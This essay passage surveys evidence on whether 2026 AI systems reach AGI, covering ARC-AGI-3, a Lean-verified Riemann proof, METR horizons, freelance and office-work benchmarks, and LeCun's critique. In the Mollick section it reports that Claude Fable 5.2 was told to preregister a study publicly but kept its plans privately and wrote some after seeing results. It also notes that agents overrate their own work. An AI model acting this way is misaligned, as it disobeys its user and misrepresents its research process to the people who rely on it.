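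ARC Prize measured human performance by testing nearly 500 members of the public in San Francisco, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. The figures for the 25 games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%.

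The score depends on how many actions a player uses. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle person as the baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* then gives this formula:

level score = (baseline actions ÷ AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose five people finish a level in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 77 actions. The baseline is 30. An AI that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or about 0.56, and one that takes 60 scores 0.25. An AI that takes 24 would score 1.56, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, but the official scorer applies it afterwards, as *VISTA* (2026) explains. ARC Prize stops a run after five times the human number of actions, here 150, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing.

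Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first. If the AI scored 0.56 on level four and 1 on the others, its score for the game would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.56 + 5)/15, or 88%. If it never finished level five, it could score at most 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can reason without limit between them. A high score therefore means that the model learned from little experience, though the run may be expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt, before bonuses.

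### Why Astra has two scores

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2%. The previous record was 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model looks at the screen, reasons, and writes a reply containing its move and any notes for later. The model gets its notes back on the next turn, but not its reasoning.

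The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record grows too long, the software compresses it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
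| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping Astra's reasoning mattered more than increasing the amount of it. Astra scored 34 points higher with reasoning set to "none" in the adapter than at maximum in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting.

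The table also helps assess a complaint about OpenAI's launch. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which later became 99.9%. Both are real results at different settings. OpenAI published the best of six results, but the worst was 96.7%, so the choice made little difference to this score.

The Standard harness tests every company's model the same way, so the fair comparison is between 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many reports instead compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which combines gains from the model with gains from the software. Sol also did much better with preserved reasoning and compression. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran it that way and claimed that it then beat Opus 5.

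The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI systems with people, because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago and nobody counts that as outside help. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it now reports both scores.

A harness can give a model human knowledge of the games. In an early experiment, researchers at Duke University built one around Opus 4.6 after studying a few public games. It raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1% and left it at 0% on another. OpenAI's adapter doesn't fit that pattern, because its memory management isn't specific to any game and Astra did well on almost every hidden game.

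Other companies have caught up since October. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which ARC Prize added on 17 November. These scores may also depend on software that preserves reasoning, so they don't show which model is best. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the original ARC puzzles, where a model sees a few solved examples and must give the next answer. It scored only 2.55% on the games, so skill at the older puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at exploring.

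### What full marks leave out

In the adapter at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only people who finished the level, so Astra was compared with players who were better than typical. ARC Prize says it was wrong about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. It had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

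Astra kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. One note reads "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the player's position, what it is carrying and its direction. These notes are good evidence that the model was building an account of the rules as it played.

ARC Prize refuses to call Astra an AGI because it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a narrow range of skills. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, nothing on the screen changes while the player is thinking, and every game has a fixed goal that the player can discover. None of these conditions holds when looking after a toddler, for example. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency",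 which is only part of human intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a model can match a person's efficiency, solving a level in the same number of moves, without forming the same ideas or revising the same guesses. The difference matters most when the situation changes and the old solution stops working.

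A more awkward problem is that the ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out what a model learned before the test. Chollet's definition divides performance by both prior knowledge and experience, but the score counts only experience gained in the game. ARC Prize thinks that developers, perhaps unintentionally, trained earlier models on so many puzzles like those in the first two ARC tests that those tests became less informative. While solving one such puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of colours, in which 3 is green, although the prompt never mentioned that numbering.

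Something similar could happen with games. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, so memorising the public set would not be enough. But a company could train a model on thousands of other invented games. The model would then be more like an experienced gamer than a first-time player, and its score would overstate how quickly it could learn less similar tasks. The scores of late 2026 can't rule this out.

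### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose inputs and outputs are complex numbers (numbers with a "real" and an "imaginary" part). The function is known to equal zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that every other input for which it equals zero has a real part of exactly one half.

Those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, missing the true count by roughly 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can never grow more than a little faster than the square root of the range. Many theorems in number theory had the form "if the Riemann hypothesis holds, then ...".

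Two announcements about Claude and the Riemann Hypothesis are easy to confuse. According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that an unreleased version of Claude had increased the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. This result was partial because a single zero in the wrong place would refute the hypothesis. Alpöge released the full proof on 20 November after about six weeks of work with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which also confirms the release date.

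Alpöge chose the approach. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. To show that there were few points of a certain kind, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that equals zero many times over at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it equals zero ten times over at each point, there can be at most 100 points. Checking the repeats requires calculus, which has no direct counterpart for whole numbers.

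The new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be, but Freedom Bunker says Claude supplied the chain. Both quote Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admitted that he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which draws on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

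Anthropic, his employer, had gone public the day before his announcement. Others could check that the proof was correct, but the division of credit still depends on his word.

He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and researchers who develop the language and its main library, checked four things:

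- **The right statement:** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined.
- **Working code:** dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same result.
- **A match between the two:** a pair of independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement and not some easier one.
- **Valid steps:** several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the whole argument.

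Lean's checker can verify another program's work without circularity because it applies fixed rules of logic to each line, whereas a language model might judge whether an argument seems plausible. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the checker is unlikely to appear in others written separately. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

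Alpöge says his method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a broader claim with more consequences. The communities' statement certifies only the original.

Nobody yet understands the whole proof. Alpöge later told readers that the 250,000-page figure circulated for the written version was a joke. Business Standard quotes him conceding that "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," and he expects a much simpler argument to emerge. James Maynard, a leading number theorist at Oxford, said he was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

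The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The delay is about the prize and the explanation of the proof, and is no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

Now that the proof has been certified, critics of the claim that AGI has arrived can no longer treat AI's contributions to mathematics as minor. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* said that machines capable of paradigm-shifting innovation were still well out of reach. That judgement now looks wrong if Claude found the proof's central step.

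The same paper argues that today's models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and an exact way to tell whether an answer is right. Mathematics in Lean offers both, so Claude could try an argument, learn at once whether each step held, and try again, which a diplomat or a nurse can't do. An expert had also picked the problem and pointed Claude to a promising approach. The proof is very strong evidence of mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can tell immediately whether a step was correct.

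### Research problems and long tasks

FrontierMath tests mathematical skill more broadly than any single proof does. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains this collection of unpublished problems, whose answers a computer can check. When Tier 4, the hardest tier, opened in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The AGI Society gives Astra's score as 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. QbitAI adds that Astra then solved the last problem no AI had been able to solve, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

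The two percentages come from somewhat different sets of problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The revised top tier has 43 problems. The improvement over 14 months is still very large, even with a generous allowance for these changes.

However, a correct final answer is not a proof, because a model can reach the right number through an argument with a gap in it. The person who wrote the problem has also already decided that it is worth solving and has an answer, so the model doesn't have to. Astra regressed on some other technical work. Live Science reports that it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on independent tests of scientific programming and of reasoning over long documents.

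METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, records how long skilled people need for each of a range of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in this human time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

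A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 12 hours, so the horizon doesn't mean the model can be trusted to work alone for that long. In a simplified version of METR's calculation, the odds of success are the horizon divided by the length of the task. The same model then has odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, on tasks that take a person three hours.

METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures, and a model that passes nearly every task has too few failures to pin down the upper end of the curve. For example, if the ten longest tasks in a test each take a person about 16 hours, the simplified formula gives a horizon of 37 hours (16 × 7/3) for a model that passes seven of them and 144 hours (16 × 9/1) for one that passes nine. Two more passes, which could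 be lucky guesses, raise the estimate from about one working week to more than three. Better measurements need more long tasks, and someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one.

METR's figures are sensitive to its statistical assumptions even below that limit. In March it revised those assumptions, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That reduction is small compared with the rise from minutes to hours, so the upward trend remains.

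### Older tests of general intelligence

All these results come from tests that developers and researchers built for current AI systems. The AGI Society, a scholarly association, compared Astra with tests proposed long before Astra existed. The Society says there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, so passing or failing any one of them would not settle whether Astra is AGI.

The AGI Society had no direct result for Astra on Turing's imitation game, which tests conversation, or on the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. For both, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra may well do at least as well as those models, but nobody had shown this.

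Other proposed tests require a machine to complete a whole activity. In the Robot Student Test, a machine would enrol at a university and earn a degree like other students. To pass Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, it would have to do the jobs that people are paid for. In the Coffee Test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. A language model cannot attempt the Coffee Test without a robot, so Astra's published scores don't measure this ability. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

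The AGI Society also objects to adding together the achievements of different systems. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the argument, and Astra helped to check it. The Riemann proof used an internal version of Claude, so it would be a mistake to credit Astra with all of this work.

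The objection has less force against the claim that AI as a whole is close to AGI. Models from three companies now learn the ARC games efficiently, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have produced serious new mathematics. Memorised answers or one company's favourable choice of tests are unlikely to explain that much success. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can reason well in settings with clear rules and a reliable way to check success, including settings new to the model.

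These results are much weaker evidence of ability outside those settings. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a player can remember a lesson from one game and use it a month later, and Lean's standard for what counts as a proof stays fixed. An ordinary job involves both remembering lessons over long periods and adapting when the standards for good work change. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks that run across several programs.

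## Which kinds of computer work and learning still defeat them?

The business tasks in AutomationBench need only a computer, so the argument that AGI doesn't require a body can't excuse a low score. Scores have risen since Astra's 41.4%. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These percentages alone don't show which parts of the work the models get wrong.

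### Mollick's trial of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, used Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026 and judged it "almost" an AGI. By AGI he meant an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most actual jobs, because using a computer is only part of them.

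Some tasks went extremely well. Mollick owns a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, and as far as he can tell, nobody has published instructions for reprogramming it. From a single prompt, Fable studied the keyboard's software, figured out how its lights and knob respond to commands, and produced six playable games.

Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year while taking 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would alert equipment salespeople to park and water projects before bidding opened. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had handed in the plan. He then stopped the experiment because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor service. Fable can evidently plan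 a business, but the experiment ended before showing whether it can run one.

The failures were mostly failures of taste. Mollick asked for a fun website based on a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered all 35 major works on Auden's list, and Mollick found no major errors. But its first version was a fifteen-week course with tests, which he calls "accurate and joyless", and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about the poem.

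Its research paper had a similar fault. Fable found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50, but several later records of business activity showed no comparable changes. Mollick rates this above what he expects from second-year doctoral students. However, the paper is 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to preregister the study by publishing the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Fable instead kept the plans in its own files and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in. This is a more serious fault than bad taste because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from fitting their hypotheses to their data.

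Fable fixed each problem with the Auden site within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them itself. He isn't sure whether the cause was the model, his instructions or a difference in taste, and a capable junior colleague might also hand in a dull first draft.

In this informal test, Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and gave no human the same assignments. His verdict is also hard to use as a measurement, because he had already called OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a form of "Jagged AGI" in April 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) and now uses the same label for a far stronger model. In 2025 his reason for calling them jagged was unreliability, but he now says that simple errors are no longer the main problem.

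Other people have noticed similar weaknesses. Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser safeguards, describes an exercise in which experts used it on research problems. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing loosely relevant papers and overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz says OpenAI's latest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

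### Whole jobs, judged as a client would

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled test of whether AI systems can produce work of professional quality. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, along with the original briefs and files. One project was to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Others involved making an animated advertisement, drawing a floor plan or analyzing data. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average, and the median price was $200.

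In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, an AI agent receives a project's brief and files and must return finished work. Three human reviewers compare the result with a freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass, and nearly finished work gets no credit.

The best agent passed 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on the ranking of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, figures that match Scale Labs' list. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the test with Scale, says that the score doubles every three months. The score has doubled four times in about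 a year, which fits that rate, but one more doubling would take it to 83% and the next would pass 100%.

Part of the early improvement came from a better setup for the agents. Scale gave the first agents at most $30 of computing per project. In July, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had $150 per project, up to 24 hours, and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also criticised the work until it judged the work good enough, because agents tend to overrate their own output, as Mollick's Fable did. The agents still had up to 24 hours per project in November, so the jump since July probably came more from the models themselves.

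Among the early failures, 45.6% involved amateurish quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped partway through. In 14.8%, the parts were inconsistent; a house might change shape from one view to the next. Projects with many files that must be consistent were still among the hardest in November. Agents do best at making sound effects and logos, writing reports and looking up data.

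The Center also tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI judge, which it tuned on older models and then applied to two new ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model to catch this, and current agents are poor at operating the software needed to do so. AI judges' scores on other tests of professional work deserve the same suspicion, especially when the AI models being tested are new.

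The freelancer's version is the standard here, so the human success rate is 100% by definition. If a second freelancer attempted the same 240 briefs, clients would presumably reject some of that work, though the automation rate doesn't measure how much. This makes 41.3% more impressive than it looks beside 100%.

But the test leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a profession. The test excludes talking to clients and work whose results take months to appear. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page, meaning it has neither verified the benchmark nor found it flawed.

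Epoch has also tried models on its own staff's work, which requires them to find the relevant context themselves. When one of its researchers tried to automate his job in February, AI failed every task. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described a larger trial of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models, including the two in its title. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

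### Why partial credit looks so much better

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's test of AI agents on office software, helps to explain why a model can earn 65% of the marks and still fall short of an employee's standard. It sets 108 tasks on a simulated desktop with email, banking and team chat. A skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task. In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim by following a PDF guide, picking the right amounts out of messy receipts, matching them to bank charges and finding the employee's details in an old report. An email that changes the claim arrives halfway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user.

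At the end, the scorer compares the state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, averaging 27 per task. An agent gets partial credit for the checkpoints it meets, and a "binary" point only for finishing the whole task.

| Model | Partial credit | Tasks fully completed | Cost per task attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | about $72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | about $26 |
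| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% | about $34 |

Opus 4.8 scores 54.8% with partial credit but finishes only 20.6% of the tasks. The finished tasks contribute 20.6 points, so the other 34.2 must come from the 79.4% of tasks it failed, on which it averaged about 43%. The same calculation gives 42% for GPT-5.5. The two models therefore get about equally far on tasks they fail, and Opus 4.8 leads mainly because it finishes more often.

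Small error rates also reduce completion much more than partial credit. If an agent meets each of a task's 27 checkpoints 97% of the time, independently of the others, its average partial score is 97%, but it completes only 44% of its tasks (0.97²⁷).

Full completion is a better measure than partial credit of whether AI can replace a worker. If an accounts department rejects a claim because the total is wrong, no one is reimbursed for the 26 correct entries. Partial credit is more relevant to someone who plans to finish the job, although they first have to find the mistakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, but that is a partial-credit score, so Astra may not finish more assignments.

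The agents in OSWorld 2.0 forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. These failures were a bigger problem than clicking or coding. The agents spent under 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes and repairing them. One agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, then filled it by downloading 372 MB of audio.

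The two tests give different results for long jobs. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. On the freelance projects, success did not fall with length, probably because a freelancer's hours often go into slow manual work, such as drawing, which a model does in minutes. A longer OSWorld task, by contrast, has more facts to find and keep consistent. Models seem to struggle when they have to keep track of a lot, and the time a person needs is only a rough measure of that.

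These results date from June 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models, so 20.6% probably understates what AI can do now. The previous version of the test became too easy as models improved, with Opus 4.8 scoring 83.5%. Some later scores aren't comparable with most of the original ones, however. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets agents type commands directly as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Comparing AI with people is also fairer on this test than on the freelance projects, because two people completed every task while the test was being built.

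### What a model keeps from one day to the next

An agent that drops a constraint within an hour has a problem with attention or memory. Continual learning, which concerns a longer period, means lasting improvement from experience after release, without a new training run. A language model could store what it learns in three places, which work quite differently.

| Store | What it holds | What happens when a conversation ends |
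|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers that encode everything the model learned in training | They stay as they were before it began |
| Context window | The text the model can read at this moment, including the conversation so far | It is emptied |
| External memory | Notes, files and programs saved outside the model | They remain, but the model must load them again to use them |

Training changes the weights by a rule that, in its simplest form, is:

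new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

The slope indicates whether a slightly larger weight would increase or reduce the model's errors. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times on examples from many subjects. Ordinary use reads the weights but doesn't change them. A model may follow a correction for the rest of a conversation because the correction is in its context window, but the next conversation starts from the same weights.

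Developers could keep training a model on what its users teach it. But the same weights support all its abilities, so training on one office's paperwork can damage its ability to write French or do algebra, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers would also have to keep private information from leaking between customers and retest the model for safety.

Most products therefore rely on notes. Suppose that after the 182-page paper, Mollick's Fable writes down, "Cut any analysis that does not affect the conclusion." It will read this note before its next paper, and the note may help, but the model still has to decide which analyses to cut. A doctoral student gets better at this over a dozen papers, through small corrections she couldn't fully put into words, and soon recognises a superfluous page on sight. The note records the rule but doesn't give the model that skill. It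 also takes up room in the context window, and it is useless if the model doesn't recognise that it applies.

Notes can do more than this example suggests. If an agent writes and saves a program to reconcile two kinds of invoice, it can run the program next month without working anything out again, which is very close to acquiring a skill. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thinks how a system stores its memories is a detail, and the ARC-AGI-3 results give him some support, since Astra did far better with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. But that record lasted for one game. Saved programs suit work that someone can specify exactly, and Fable's worst failures were in work that can't be specified that way.

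A fair test would be to give an agent the same kind of job every day for several months, let it take notes freely, and count its mistakes on new cases. If its mistakes fell as fast as a new employee's, it would hardly matter to an employer that the agent's weights hadn't changed.

### How much a model has to read first

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects to how the models learn. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to train on the whole internet or use vast computing power for the simplest query. He said it would be more compact than we are and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

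He complains about the models' poor sample efficiency. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 70 years would get through about three billion words. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, which is hundreds of times more.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. People start with whatever evolution built into their brains, and they learn from sight, touch and conversation as well as from print. A company can also train a model once and serve millions of users with it, so even inefficient training may cost little per user. Once trained, a model can learn some new things quickly, as Astra did with the ARC games.

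That last reply answers only part of Bach's objection. Under Chollet's definition, the reading a model did in training still counts against it. Nobody knows how much evolution should count against a person, which makes the comparison hard to settle. Definitions based on performance alone ignore how much a model has read.

In practice, the objection matters most where examples are scarce. The internet contains a great deal of code but very little about how one firm likes its reports or why an experienced editor cut a particular page. An employee can usually learn such things from a few weeks of corrections, but an AI system that needs thousands of examples can't.

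### Hassabis's list after seven months

In an April 2026 interview, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and expects AGI within a few years, said researchers still had to solve problems with continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026).

Reasoning has improved the most since then. The new mathematics and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are strong evidence of this. Mantell and Stewart add that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The basic logical slips that Hassabis mentioned are harder to track, because a model can make fewer of them on tests and still surprise its users with one.

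Inconsistency is still a weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK. If every question were equally hard, it would be right about 91% of the time on any one attempt. Many people would make as many mistakes, but an employer can learn which of its staff are careless and about what. A model that answers the same question differently from one day to the next is harder to supervise.

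The evidence on memory is mixed. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days to produce a working operating system. This is a company's account of its own experiment, and software is an unusually favorable test, because the code records what the agents have done and they can run it to find errors. Agents working on the expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 have neither a record like this nor a similar way to check their work.

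Progress has at least been broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that abilities mostly rise continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few. On the freelance projects, the leading score more than doubled between July and November, a gain unlikely to have come from just one kind of task.

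AI systems have made the least progress in continual learning. The top score on freelance projects rose from 15.8% to 41.3% because Anthropic released new models, and Fable 5 learned nothing from the projects it failed. For general skills, frequent releases may be an adequate substitute for continual learning, since each new version has more knowledge. They help much less with learning a particular office's habits, which aren't in any developer's training data.

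## Does general intelligence require skill in the physical world?

Poor memory and poor judgment limit AI even in work that needs only a computer. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI has a more serious weakness in physical tasks, such as driving a car or clearing a table. Hours after Elon Musk announced the arrival of superintelligence in November 2026, LeCun replied in a post that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026).

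### LeCun's argument

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and an eight-year-old can do many household tasks without any training for them.
2. Machines have far more data, including billions of hours of driving, but nobody has built a level-5 car or a robot that comes close to the eight-year-old.
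3. A learner that gets less skill out of more data lacks something that people have, namely a mental model of the physical world that predicts the results of actions.
4. A system without such a model falls short of human intelligence.
5. So today's AI falls short of human intelligence, and it certainly isn't superintelligent.

LeCun has made this case for years. At Davos in January 2026, he said that systems which pass the bar exam and write code "don't really deal with the real world" (Fortune, 2026). He also has a commercial interest in it, because he left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts AMI Labs' first funding round at a reported $1 billion.

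Other critics usually conclude that AI isn't "general", but LeCun avoids that word. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that human intelligence is "not general at all". He says evolution specialised us for survival, which is why a $30 gadget can beat us at chess. His standard is "human-level AI", meaning AI with all the capabilities of humans. Someone who thinks AGI needs only broad mental competence could therefore accept his first three premises and still say that AGI has arrived.

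The third premise depends on a wider claim about continuous, noisy data. A language model can give a probability to every word that might come next, because its vocabulary is finite. A model can't do the same for every possible frame of a video, because there are too many. Even for a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible versions has more than 470,000 digits. In LeCun's example of a camera panning across a room, a model might predict that a wall will appear, but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet.

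The size of that number explains why the problem is hard, but it doesn't prove the problem is insoluble, because a model can generate a plausible image without listing all the alternatives. If LeCun is right, the weakness should extend to anything we measure with sensors, such as an engine, a factory or a patient. That makes his claim easier to test, because researchers could check how well a model predicts an engine's temperature without giving the model a body.

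Some of his earlier claims now look wrong. In 2024, he said that language models "can't really reason" and certainly can't plan (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The ARC games and the Riemann proof are strong evidence that AI systems can now do both. He might reply that these systems are no longer pure language models, as he says of systems that generate many candidate answers and select the best. He also said that language models lacked persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world, and AI systems are still much weaker in these areas than in reasoning and planning.

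### Hawking, the teenager and the taxi

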